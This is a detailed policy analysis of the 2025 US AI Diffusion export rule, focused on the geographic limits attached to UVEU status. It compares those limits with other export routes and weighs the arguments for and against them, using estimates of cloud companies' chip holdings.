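BIS did not state a period for the February and August reports, so it was unclear which day's figures belonged in them. Taken literally, "measured on the reporting dates" means that a company had to know where all its chips were on August 1 and report it the same day. A company with data centers in dozens of countries would have found it more natural to use the June 30 figures it had already prepared for the July report. If it was at 52 percent abroad on June 30 and installed enough chips in the United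 States in July to get down to 49 percent, it would have failed on the June 30 figures but passed on the August 1 figures.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's comment was one of 67 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had received by mid-May 2025. The association complained about the burden of monitoring and record-keeping but did not discuss the February and August reporting dates. The first of those dates after the compliance deadline would have been August 1, 2025, but the bureau had stopped enforcing the rule by then.

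### Which company in a group held the status

A subsidiary could qualify for UVEU status through a parent headquartered in Tier 1. But BIS wrote paragraph 6 to apply "only for" holders that were themselves headquartered in Tier 1, and did not mention parents there. On a literal reading, the Malaysian subsidiary of an American company could have held the status without being subject to any of the three limits.

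BIS clearly did not intend this. It wrote in the preamble that "all UVEUs" would be subject to the limits, and section 748.15 applies them to UVEU holders in general. Those passages probably close the gap for the 25 and 7 percent limits. They are less effective for the 50 percent limit, which even the preamble applies only to holders headquartered in the United States. An American group might have had its Irish subsidiary apply and then argued that the holder was Irish. The committee that reviewed applications could have rejected such an application.

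The arrangement might have backfired in any case. Under paragraph 6, a holder's total included the chips of its subsidiaries and parents, but the paragraph does not mention sister companies. The omission may have been deliberate, because BIS did include "other subsidiaries of the same parent" in its exception for chip manufacturing. On that reading, if the Irish subsidiary had owned all 300,000 of the example company's foreign H100-equivalents and an American sister company had owned the 700,000 in the United States, the Irish company's total would have been only 300,000. It would then have had 33 percent of its computing power in Tier 2 and 20 percent in Malaysia, above the limits of 25 and 7 percent.

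If the American parent had applied instead, both subsidiaries' chips would have counted and the group would have complied, so the total could have depended on which company applied. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to define "headquartered" and to give companies a way to confirm where their controlling headquarters was.

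## How the status compared with other routes into Tier 2 countries

An American company that wanted AI chips in Malaysia would not have needed UVEU status. It could have placed only small orders, applied for an ordinary license or, on the better reading of the rule, applied for NVEU status. The geographic limits applied only to UVEU holders, and for many companies another route would have allowed more chips there than UVEU status would have.

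| Route | Most the company could have placed in one Tier 2 country | Used up the country's cap? | Geographic limits? | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 H100-equivalents a year, shared across all countries | No | No | Certification and notices to BIS |
| Ordinary license | Whatever remained of about 50,000 | Yes | No | A separate application for each country, with a purchase order |
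| NVEU | 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | No | No | Security conditions and a separate approval for each country |
| UVEU | 7 percent of the company's worldwide total | No | Yes | Security conditions, one approval, notice of new sites |

### Small orders and ordinary licenses

BIS meant the small-order exception for quantities "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models", according to its notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*. The annual limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so an American group with subsidiaries in ten countries would have had to divide one allowance among them. However, according to the text in AGORA, a Tier 1 owner could count its purchases against the allowance of another company that would operate the chips. An American company buying for three independent Malaysian operators could apparently have used three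 allowances.

For anything larger, the company could have applied for a license. It would have had to submit a purchase order, and BIS would generally have limited the license to the quantity ordered. These licenses would normally have lasted one year instead of the usual four, which is short for a data center that takes several years to fill.

The country allocation was a bigger obstacle, because all licensed buyers in a country shared about 50,000 H100-equivalents for all three years. BIS could have doubled the allocation for a country whose government gave the United States security assurances, but it named no such countries when it published the rule. The company in the earlier example wanted to add 130,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, which would have exceeded even a doubled allocation. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm writing in the National Law Review, complained that every country had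 the same allocation, from India to the Solomon Islands.

### Whether the cap applied to Tier 1 companies

BIS's license policy contains two instructions that apply to an American company building a data center in Malaysia. It gives a presumption of approval to applications for companies headquartered in Tier 1, without requiring that the site be in Tier 1. It also applies the country allocation to applications for Tier 2 destinations. Until Malaysia used up its allocation, the two instructions would have had the same result. After that, BIS would have had to approve the application under the first and deny it under the second.

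Arnold & Porter (2025) and Perkins Coie both read the presumption of approval as covering companies headquartered in Tier 1. Perkins Coie described the allocation as part of a separate policy for "all other exports". If that is right, such a company could have continued to obtain licenses for Malaysia after local companies no longer could. It would not have had to meet the geographic limits or the security conditions, and UVEU status would have been worth much less.

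The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably did not intend this. Its allocation paragraph expressly excludes companies headquartered in Tier 3, but not those headquartered in Tier 1. BIS also told companies that any computing power licensed to a company without one of the two data-center authorizations would count against the host country's allocation. Lennart Heim of RAND, a research organization, gave the same account in ChinaTalk's podcast episode *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, saying that the cap applied to everyone and that Amazon's cloud business would use up part of it if it came first.

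These statements establish how BIS would have counted the chips, but do not fully establish what it would have done once a country reached its cap. BIS could have counted an American company's chips against Malaysia's allocation and still approved the company's later applications, but a company planning a large site could not safely have relied on that.

### The NVEU ceilings and the break-even sizes

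Each NVEU holder had its own cap on the cumulative number of chips in each country where BIS approved it. The cap, in H100-equivalents, started at 40,000 in the first quarter of 2025, rose by 20,000 a quarter until early 2026, and then rose by 50,000 a quarter until it reached 320,000 in 2027.

UVEU had no fixed ceiling on the number of chips, so how it compared with the other routes depends on the company's size. Dividing each of the other routes' ceilings by 0.07 gives the worldwide chip total at which a company could have placed the same number of chips under UVEU's 7 percent limit.

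| Ceiling | Million TPP | H100-equivalents | Company total at which 7 percent is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, one year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 24,000 |
| NVEU, first quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 571,000 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 713,000 |
| NVEU, fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 1.4 million |
| NVEU, fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 3.9 million |
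| NVEU, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 4.6 million |

A company with fewer than 571,000 H100-equivalents would have had a lower ceiling under UVEU than under NVEU from the beginning. A company of exactly that size would have had to grow eightfold in two years, or about 2.8 times a year, to keep its UVEU ceiling level with the NVEU one. The White House fact sheet released with the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), equated the 7 percent share with hundreds of thousands of chips. To place even 200,000 H100-equivalents in one country, a company would have needed about 2.9 million worldwide.

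The fixed ceilings would have allowed fewer physical chips as hardware improved. Barath Harithas calculated in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that 320,000 H100-equivalents came to about 84,400 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and the 50,000 in a country allocation to about 13,200. A UVEU holder, by contrast, would have raised its own ceiling in TPP by upgrading its data centers worldwide.

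### What this meant for companies of different sizes

A hyperscaler with 5 million H100-equivalents could have placed 350,000 each in Malaysia and India under UVEU, more than under any other route. One with 1 million could have placed only 70,000 in each country, less than the NVEU ceiling from the third quarter of 2025 onward. For the smaller company, the main advantage of UVEU would have been needing only one approval, instead of 20, to build data centers in 20 countries.

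A small American cloud company with 50,000 H100-equivalents would have gained very little from the status. After bringing its sites up to the security standards, it could have placed up to 3,500 in any one Tier 2 country and 12,500 across all of them. It could have accumulated 5,100 in Malaysia over three years without any approval by sending all its small orders there. For a somewhat larger project, an ordinary license would have been the obvious choice while Malaysia's allocation lasted.

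UVEU would have been useless to a newcomer planning its first data center in Malaysia. The status allowed an operator to place no more than 7 percent of its chips in any one Tier 2 country, and all of the newcomer's would have been in Malaysia. To install 10,000 H100-equivalents there, it would first have needed about 133,000 elsewhere. Neither a license nor NVEU had this condition. NVEU was also open to operators without a track record, since BIS would accept a "credible plan" for security and compliance instead.

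### Choosing NVEU instead

Based on the figures above, a large American company might have avoided the geographic limits simply by applying for NVEU, but lawyers disagreed about whether such a company was eligible. Morrison Foerster described NVEU as a status for companies that could not get UVEU, and Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), presented it as the route for all other countries. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) described it as open to companies headquartered outside the arms-embargoed countries, which would include American ones.

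Kelley Drye's reading is better. In *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made NVEU available to "all entities" headquartered or located in a broad set of country groups, and neither the notice nor the regulation excludes companies that qualify for UVEU. BIS also told companies that, "with certain limitations", applicants could come from anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. A Malaysian subsidiary of an American company could have qualified for NVEU through its location alone.

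The company in the earlier example, which wanted 190,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, would have needed a worldwide total of about 2.7 million under UVEU. Under NVEU it would not have had to expand anywhere else, but it would have had to wait until the third quarter of 2026, when the ceiling was due to rise from 170,000 to 220,000. If its total was doubling every year from January 2025, it would have reached 2.7 million at about the same time. NVEU would have helped most if the company was growing more slowly than that or did not want to build so much at home.

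The NVEU route had drawbacks. The company would have needed a separate authorization for each country and would have had to hand over its customer list. It would also have had to explain how it could verify that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals between them and nearby servers. BIS set no 30-day target for NVEU decisions and could have sought assurances from the host government before approving.

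BIS could also have closed the gap itself. Unlike a UVEU applicant, an NVEU applicant could face requirements beyond supplement 10, depending on the location and its risks. The reviewing committee could have made geographic shares a condition of an American company's NVEU approval, or rejected the application and suggested that the company apply for UVEU status.

### Holding both

The regulation did not prevent one company from holding both UVEU and NVEU status, but holding both would not have raised its limits, because chips obtained by any route counted toward a UVEU holder's shares. A company at the 7 percent limit in Malaysia would have exceeded it by adding chips there under NVEU, an ordinary license or the small-order exception.

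The company could have avoided the geographic limits only by forgoing UVEU status. With NVEU approvals in ten countries, it could have had 1 million H100-equivalents in Tier 2 by the end of 2025 and none in the United States. BIS would probably not have welcomed such an application from a hyperscaler. But under the text of the rule, the limits were a condition of a single worldwide approval that companies did not have to seek.

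### The advantage to large American companies

Critics said the design favored large American cloud companies. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, pointed out on ChinaTalk that hyperscalers already had the lawyers, compliance teams and FedRAMP certifications that the rule required. He doubted that a small cloud supplier in Nepal would get through the NVEU process, though he wondered whether such a company should be building an AI data center.

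Harithas thought the difference in approval times would have been especially damaging. Developers in Malaysia had borrowed heavily to build sites for advanced AI chips, and they would have owed loan payments even if the racks were empty. In the CSIS analysis, he expected them to lease the space to Tier 1 hyperscalers that could "deploy immediately under UVEU status". That overstates the speed, since a holder had to give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site. A developer with no prospect of an early NVEU decision would still have had an incentive to lease. NVEU applicants from Tier 2 countries also depended on their governments, because supplement 10 made an arrangement with the United States a condition of eligibility.

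The complaint is weaker on the number of chips. A Malaysian company with NVEU status could have had 100,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia at the end of 2025, and an American UVEU holder would have needed 1.4 million worldwide to match it there. The Malaysian company would have been at a disadvantage in expanding abroad, because it would have needed a new approval for each country.

The American companies' advantage might also have led to competition cases abroad. A local cloud company that lost customers while it waited for approval could have complained to its national competition authority about an American rival's growing market power. The complaint would have been hard to argue because the advantage came from US export law rather than the rival's conduct. The European Union would have been a plausible place for such a dispute. *Silent Saboteurs*, a critique of American AI policy by the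 research firm Rhodium Group, states that the division into tiers fractured the EU's internal market.

Defenders of UVEU replied to these complaints that it would have increased the computing power available to customers in Tier 2. Five holders with 1 million H100-equivalents each could together have installed 350,000 in Malaysia, seven times the country's allocation, and rented them to Malaysian companies, while the allocation remained available to local buyers. Goodrich argued that a country such as Thailand would gain more from spending $5 billion on getting its businesses to use AI than on building a national AI cloud.

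Renting computing power addresses the worry about scarcity better than the worry about dependence. Heim compared it to the international banking system, where access is available on demand but someone else can cut it off. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, added that companies learn from running their own machines. He cited an argument that the Chinese developer DeepSeek owed some of its efficiency to the 15 years its parent hedge fund had spent operating its own servers. A Malaysian company renting from an American hyperscaler would have had the computing power without that experience, and Harithas expected that the cost of moving its data, staff and software would make it hard to leave the provider.

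## Why the limits were set, and the objections to them

BIS set out the geographic limits in one paragraph of the rule's preamble and did not explain their purpose. Officials gave reasons for the rule as a whole, and analysts suggested more. These reasons explain some of the limits better than others.

### Keeping the largest training clusters at home

Keeping the training of the most advanced models at home is the purpose with the clearest official support. The White House wrote that UVEU status would strengthen American and allied leadership "while keeping frontier training at home". Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes* reports that Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, told reporters on January 13, 2025, that the infrastructure for frontier training would be in America or in the countries of its closest allies.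 He did not want it to move offshore like chip and battery manufacturing, which cost hundreds of billions of dollars to bring back.

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave more weight to the risk of theft than to industrial concerns. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of thousands of chips wired together to work on one task. BIS reasoned that it could influence who trained such models by controlling where the clusters were, and it wanted them in places with a low risk of diversion. It also expected that a slower spread of clusters would give officials time to understand the risks of each generation of models before the largest clusters appeared elsewhere. But it acknowledged that American developers "may need to build large clusters" abroad to keep their lead.

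The 50 percent limit fits Sullivan's industrial argument better than the security one. BIS trusted the 18 partner countries enough to let their companies buy chips almost freely, yet an American holder could not have put more than half its computing power there. BIS did say that even exports to an ally carry some risk of theft, but that risk would have been the same for a Canadian company's chips in Norway, and a Canadian company did not have to keep any share in the United States. A limit for American companies alone makes more sense if the worry was that an American industry would move abroad.

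However, none of the three percentages limited the size of a cluster. BIS said it set the NVEU ceilings about 12 months behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models. The ceiling for the end of 2026 was 270,000 H100-equivalents, so BIS must have expected a frontier cluster to need roughly that many at the end of 2025. A UVEU holder with 3.9 million H100-equivalents worldwide could have put 270,000 in one Tier 2 country without exceeding 7 percent, and all of them at one site if it could get enough power. Only the separate restriction on training would have stopped it from using them to train a frontier model. A company with 1 million could have put at most 70,000 in one Tier 2 country, far too few for a frontier cluster by this measure.

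The limits required an American holder to keep at least 50 percent of its chips in the United States and at most 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. It would therefore always have had at least seven times as much computing power at home as in, say, the United Arab Emirates.

### Preventing a build-up in one country

Officials said much less about this purpose. The White House described the 7 percent figure as something a trusted company was allowed to do, and neither it nor BIS explained why there should be a per-country limit.

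*With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institution, traces the rule to the 2023 export controls, which required licenses for advanced chips going to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The US government approved some of those licenses only after months of negotiation. To get Nvidia chips, the Emirati company G42 had to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. According to Carnegie, officials wanted to replace such deals with a standard procedure, but they also wanted to stop American companies from moving computing power to "nondemocratic, nonallied states". The 7 percent limit would have served the second aim directly.

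Malaysia may have been as much of a concern. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that the country was adding about three gigawatts of data-center capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. By contrast, CSIS found that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia had fairly little confirmed capacity through 2027, although both planned much more for later.

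If every UVEU holder had kept to the 7 percent limit, no Tier 2 country could have had more than 7 percent of the holders' combined computing power. But the limit did not cover anyone else's chips. BIS allowed several NVEU holders to operate in the same country, each with up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027. Three such companies in the Emirates could have had 960,000 between them without exceeding any numerical limit. To prevent this, BIS would have had to refuse an application or attach conditions.

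### Making trusted cloud companies the channel

The White House wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Sullivan also spoke of giving close trading partners a reason to use "trusted vendors" that met American security requirements. Carnegie wrote that officials "sought to use American cloud providers as gatekeepers" for AI in countries where they feared diversion to China or remote use by Chinese companies.

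Rhodium Group inferred a more ambitious aim, to make other countries dependent on American infrastructure and standards before China could produce enough chips to offer an alternative. CSIS thought the likely result was a "de facto lock-in". No official publicly described the aim that way, though the remark about American rails comes fairly close.

UVEU status itself would have served this purpose well, but the geographic limits worked against it. A holder that reached 7 percent in Malaysia would have had to stop adding capacity there, even though BIS had already vetted it and might have known much less about the company that served the next customer instead. Officials apparently accepted that drawback to keep computing power at home. Because they had to balance the two aims, it is more surprising that they did not explain the numbers.

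### Where the numbers came from

BIS gave no reason in the rule for the 25, 7 or 50 percent figures. The White House mentioned only the 7 percent figure and did not explain it, and Export Compliance Daily's account of the press call includes no explanation from Sullivan or Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. By contrast, the preamble's next paragraphs give the NVEU ceilings and describe the analysis of cluster sizes behind them.

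The best clue to why BIS chose these limits comes from CSIS, which used SemiAnalysis data to report that the United States already had over 50 percent of AI data-center capacity and that Tier 1 as a whole had more than 75 percent. Those percentages match the minimum shares that an American holder would have had to keep in each area. BIS may therefore have based the minimums on the industry's existing distribution. This is only an inference, and an industry average doesn't show how the limits would have affected any one company. A company with 90 percent of its chips in the United States would have had a lot of room to expand abroad, while one with 40 percent there would already have been in violation.

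The 7 percent limit has no similar match. It may have been meant to make holders spread their foreign sites over at least four countries, or to bring a hyperscaler's ceiling close to the 320,000 allowed to an NVEU holder. It may also have been just a compromise. Carnegie describes a long and sometimes contentious process among government agencies that left the rule full of compromises and carve-outs.

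### The case for the limits

Supporters mostly defended the rule as a whole. Lennart Heim of RAND said on ChinaTalk that a ban on shipping AI chips to China leaves a large gap, because a Chinese developer can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet. He also thought the status would save work for BIS, which had too little money. The agency could approve Microsoft once instead of reviewing each shipment to the Emirates, and could concentrate on the largest data centers.

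Jimmy Goodrich argued that BIS could not check every data center in the world without first knowing where they all were. In October 2023, BIS had asked the industry for other ways to prevent diversion, including controls built into the chips, and got what he called a lukewarm response. That left a system of approvals and reports. A further benefit, according to CSIS, was that fewer spare chips would be in circulation, so fewer could end up in China.

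Officials also believed they had little time. One told reporters that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that a delay would let buyers stockpile chips, as Huawei had done before earlier controls. Carnegie notes that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the rule's approach in the Wall Street Journal.

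These are good arguments for vetting data-center owners and tracking their chips, but they do little to explain why a vetted owner should also have to keep a certain share of those chips at home. The best argument for that requirement is probably Carnegie's, that the United States and its allies wanted physical control over the most capable systems. A percentage was also more practical than a fixed ceiling because BIS did not have to forecast the industry's growth, which it had to do three years ahead for NVEU holders.

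### Objections to the whole rule

Company statements were fierce but rarely specific. Nvidia called the restrictions "unprecedented and misguided" and said the government had drafted them in secret. Carnegie quotes Oracle as calling the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea". Neither remark is about the percentage limits, though Oracle had a particular reason to dislike them, because CSIS thought the company's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably exceed the 7 percent limit.

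Heim wondered how much of the anger reflected real losses. A new administration was about to take office, and companies may have seen a chance to stop the rule. Jordan Schneider found it curious that Google, Amazon and Microsoft did not support a rule that could have eliminated many of their competitors. Goodrich was less surprised, saying that industries hardly ever welcome a new regulator and citing carmakers and seatbelts as an example.

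Trade groups complained about the rulemaking process as well as the rule's content. The Semiconductor Industry Association said there had been no formal consultation with industry. Raimondo replied that her department had "taken pains" to consult, and Sullivan said that agencies had considered private-sector views at meetings over eight months. Both accounts could be true, since agencies can hold informal meetings without publishing a draft for comment.

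The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the principle of setting limits. In its comment to BIS, it argued that AI companies need users all over the world, both for the data those users generate and for the revenue that funds further research. "Any limit represents a limit on training data", it wrote. This objection applies only weakly to the geographic limits, which governed where a company kept its chips. BIS placed no new restrictions on serving foreign users through apps and APIs, so a company at its limit in Brazil could still have served any number of Brazilian users by running some of their requests elsewhere.

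Objections to the shares themselves were rarer. In its comment, the Semiconductor Industry Association complained about locking in capacity abroad and warned that UVEU seemed designed to create a "global oligopoly" of large cloud companies. Rhodium Group wrote that the ratios and caps "defy market logic in some cases". The more detailed arguments below also apply to the shares, even those made about the whole rule.

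### Power and customers

A fixed percentage does not vary with where a company can get electricity or where its customers are. Patel said that the West had a shortage of data-center capacity and that there would have been nowhere to install many of the chips meant for other countries. "You can't reshore everything", he said. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Egan (2025) adds that slow permitting and limited energy supplies were holding back construction in the United States.

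An official could have answered that this was the point. Companies go where power is cheap and construction is easy, and without a limit they might gradually have moved the industry abroad. But a limit on shares cannot create power plants, and under this one a shortage at home would have held back growth overseas as well. Let $U$ be an American holder's computing power in the United States and $T$ its total. Because $T$ could be at most twice $U$, the most it could have placed in one Tier 2 country was:

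$$0.07\,T \leq 0.07 \times 2U = 0.14\,U$$

The company in the earlier example had 700,000 H100-equivalents in the United States. If it could not get power for more there, it could not have had more than 98,000 in Malaysia, however much it built in Europe or Japan. Carnegie, otherwise sympathetic, wrote that the rule made sense only together with reforms to American permitting and energy policy.

The part of the objection about customers is weaker, because people can use a model from far away. Still, Heim noted that companies such as OpenAI want local servers to reduce delays and to meet requirements about where data must stay. A distant server can be fast enough, but it can't meet those requirements.

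### Whether the training restrictions were enough

The rule already required a holder to get permission before training a controlled model outside Tier 1. If the main risk was that somebody would train a dangerous model there, BIS may not have needed to limit the number of chips as well.

One reason for the limits is that it is harder to check how chips are used than where they are. The same chips can train a model or answer users' questions, and an inspector cannot tell which they are doing by counting servers. A promise not to train models also binds only the company that made it, so it would not bind a host government that seized a data center. The limits would have reduced how many chips such a government could take.

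Because the limits were shares of each holder's total, they would have protected against seizure very unevenly. A holder with 5 million H100-equivalents could have had 350,000 in one country, which BIS's estimates suggest was more than enough for a frontier cluster in 2025. A small holder would have been limited to a few thousand, even though seizure of its chips posed almost no such danger. A ceiling on the size of each foreign cluster would have protected against seizure more directly, and BIS used something close to that for NVEU holders. The limits are easier to defend as a way to keep the industry in the United States than as a security measure.

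### Chinese suppliers

The Semiconductor Industry Association warned of a "perverse effect", in which foreign customers would choose other suppliers even if their technology was worse and less secure. It cited news reports of Alibaba's cloud business expanding overseas and of a new Huawei data center in Egypt.

According to Carnegie, officials had taken this possibility seriously but saw no evidence that China could export AI chips in large numbers. Huawei did not seem to have equipped any data center outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies were still smuggling and stockpiling foreign chips for use at home. The Egyptian data center does not contradict this, since most cloud services run without advanced AI chips.

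Production figures from early 2025 support the officials. CSIS cited a projection that China would make 1.8 million of Huawei's leading AI chips by the end of that year, while American companies would have 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone. Nvidia's best chip was 5.6 to 8 times as fast as the Huawei model CSIS gave figures for. But the gap might not last. Rhodium Group cited press reports that Huawei's manufacturer had raised the share of its AI chips that were usable from 20 to 40 percent within a year.

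CSIS was more worried about a slower reaction. Tier 2 countries might develop simpler chips of their own and build on open models, many of them Chinese, instead of accepting dependence on Washington or turning to Beijing. Their chips would only need to be good enough for most purposes, even if they did not match Nvidia's. That seems a more realistic danger than a sudden switch to Huawei, although it would have taken years.

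These objections apply mainly to the country caps and the tiers. If one American company had reached its 7 percent limit in India, an Indian customer could have gone to another American company that had not, or to a local NVEU holder. The 7 percent limits would have driven customers to Chinese suppliers only if most of the large holders had reached them in the same country.

Egan took a position between the two sides in July 2025, after the government had abandoned the rule. She rejected its broad caps because she thought that relying too much on restrictions would alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains, and she wanted the United States to promote its computing power abroad. But she also wanted to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and to have safeguards that would stop the Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States, two purposes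 that the rule's geographic limits would have served.

### The division of the European Union

Rhodium Group's objection about the EU's internal market applies to the geographic limits too. For a UVEU holder, a data center in Germany would have counted only toward the 50 percent limit, and only if the holder was American. The same data center in Poland would also have counted toward the 7 and 25 percent limits. A company can serve Polish customers from Germany without much trouble, so it would have had a good reason to build in Germany even if land and power were cheaper in Poland.

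The site was easy to move, which also limited the harm to customers. The loss would have fallen mainly on Polish landowners and builders, on Poland's tax revenue, and on its hopes for its own AI industry.

BIS had said that it chose partners partly for their measures to prevent diversion. CSIS concluded that being a loyal ally was not enough, and that some Eastern European countries had a reputation as diversion risks. That is a reason for caution about unknown buyers in Poland, but a weaker one for a UVEU holder, because its Polish site would have had to meet the same security standards as its sites in Malaysia.

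The Semiconductor Industry Association called it inexplicable that "more than twenty NATO allies" were in Tier 2. The correct number is 19, but the error does not undermine the complaint. The association proposed using the country groups already in the export regulations. BIS could have changed the tiers this way without changing the percentages. If Poland had been in Tier 1, for example, only the 50 percent limit would have applied there.

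### The growth of inference

Rhodium Group also thought that the ratios and caps could become obsolete as AI changed. Four months before the rule, OpenAI had released o1, a model that gave better answers with more computing power to work through a problem. If companies used a larger share of their chips to answer requests rather than train models, they would want more chips near their users.

Suppose a company used a fraction $q$ of its computing power for inference, and that a fraction $f$ of this had to run in Tier 2 countries because of customers' needs or local law. If it did all its training in Tier 1, it would have stayed within the 25 percent limit as long as:

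$$q \times f \leq 0.25$$

With $f$ at 0.4, a company that used half its chips for inference would have needed 20 percent of its chips in Tier 2. If inference had grown to 80 percent of its work, the company would have needed 32 percent there, and the limit would have forced it to turn away some of that work even though the security risk had not changed.

The seriousness of this problem would have depended on $f$, which could also have fallen. A user who waits a minute for a model to reason through a problem will not notice the extra fifth of a second it takes to send the request to another continent. Long reasoning therefore increases the demand for inference but weakens one of the main reasons to run it locally. Laws about where data must stay would have been harder to overcome than the delay.

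Heim also objected that ordinary computer chips keep improving and may eventually cross the performance threshold for export controls. They would then have counted in the calculation of a company's shares, even if the company hardly used them for AI.

Sullivan expected officials to adjust the controls "as new realities come forward", and Raimondo expected the next administration to make changes after the comment period. BIS promised to review the country allocations and the NVEU ceilings every year with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. It made no such promise for the 25, 7 and 50 percent limits, which had no end date.

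## Whether the limits would have changed where cloud firms built

Rhodium Group described the dispute over the geographic limits in February 2025. Supporters said the limits would have "little, if any, immediate impact" because they only reflected where AI computing power already was. Critics said the limits would restrict where American cloud companies could expand. Rhodium itself called them the most obvious constraint on the aim of making other countries depend on American AI.

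The supporters and critics could both have been right, since the supporters were talking about existing data centers and the critics about future ones. Lennart Heim, on ChinaTalk, assumed that officials had checked the current distribution before choosing the shares, and said the goal was to preserve it. CSIS thought this reasoning badly understated the harm to countries such as Malaysia, which had little AI capacity but a great deal planned.

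Most of the large projects planned for Tier 2 were public by February 2025, and the Gulf agreements followed in May. None of these projects had to comply with the limits, so they show where companies wanted to build when no limits applied. They are therefore a fair test of whether the limits would have changed where firms built, although the companies might have planned differently under the rule.

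### What the companies owned

Cloud companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they own. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that bases them on chipmakers' revenue, analysts' reports and capital spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figures for the others as just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, about 2.5 million for Amazon and just over 1 million for Oracle.

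The margins of error are large. Almost 4 million of Google's total came from its own TPU chips, for which Epoch gives a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range alone could put Google's 7 percent ceiling between about 290,000 and 385,000. Oracle's figure is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* had only one outside estimate of Oracle's chip purchases, for 2024, and put Oracle's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales at 7 to 8 percent, although Oracle's capital spending alone suggested 6 percent. At 6 percent, Oracle's total would be about a fifth smaller.

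Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, whereas BIS used whichever bit length gave the highest TPP. Nvidia's newest chips are especially fast on 4-bit numbers, so Epoch's figures probably understate the totals of companies that buy mainly from Nvidia.

Estimates for early 2025, when the rule came out, are rougher. Epoch cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation), Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. These figures are minimums for each firm's total, because they leave out earlier purchases and in-house chips. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses an estimate of 150,000 H100s for Microsoft in 2023, which raises Microsoft's minimum to 635,000. TPUs made up about four fifths of Google's total at the end of 2025. If the proportion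 was the same a year earlier, Google's total would have been about 850,000.

An upper estimate comes from working backward from the end of 2025. The LessWrong post puts Nvidia's 2023 production at around 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch puts 2024 Hopper sales at about 2.7 million and says Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Chips from before 2025 would then have been about 31 percent of the total at the end of that year:

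$$\frac{1 + 2.7}{1 + 2.7 + 8.1} \approx 0.31$$

The table's upper figures for the start of 2025 apply that percentage to each company, which assumes that all four grew at Nvidia's pace.

| Company | H100-equivalents, start of 2025 | 7 percent of that | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 7 percent of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.8–1.6 million | 59,000–110,000 | 5 million | 350,000 |
| Microsoft | 0.6–1.1 million | 44,000–77,000 | 3.5 million | 245,000 |
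| Amazon | 0.2–0.8 million | 14,000–55,000 | 2.5 million | 175,000 |
| Oracle | 0.1–0.3 million | 9,000–22,000 | 1 million | 70,000 |

### Where the chips were

Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch does not track which countries a company's chips are in, and there is no public breakdown by tier for any of the four companies' totals. In the SemiAnalysis study *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) concluded from their own count of data centers that every major American hyperscaler would have "well beyond 50%" of its computing power in the United States for the next few years. They also expected all of them to stay safely above 75 percent in Tier 1. An automated podcast summary on TubeGraph, which is weaker evidence, puts the US share at over 70 percent for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google.

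*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at only 5 percent. If Tier 1 as a whole had more than 75 percent, as CSIS reported, Europe accounted for little of that, and the American share was probably well above 50 percent.

The supporters were right about the starting point, at least for the 25 and 50 percent limits, but it would soon have stopped mattering. On the estimates above, 69 percent of the chips that companies owned at the end of 2025 had arrived that year. A company that began 2025 with no chips in the Emirates and sent 15 percent of its new ones there would have had about 10 percent of its total in the country by December, well over the 7 percent limit. To stay within the limit, it could have sent only about a tenth of the year's new chips.

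### What one data center would have used up

Companies usually announce the size of data centers in megawatts, and the number of chips per megawatt depends on the chip generation. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power in January 2026, or about one megawatt for every 1,500 H100-equivalents. Epoch notes that a whole data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so an average site has about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

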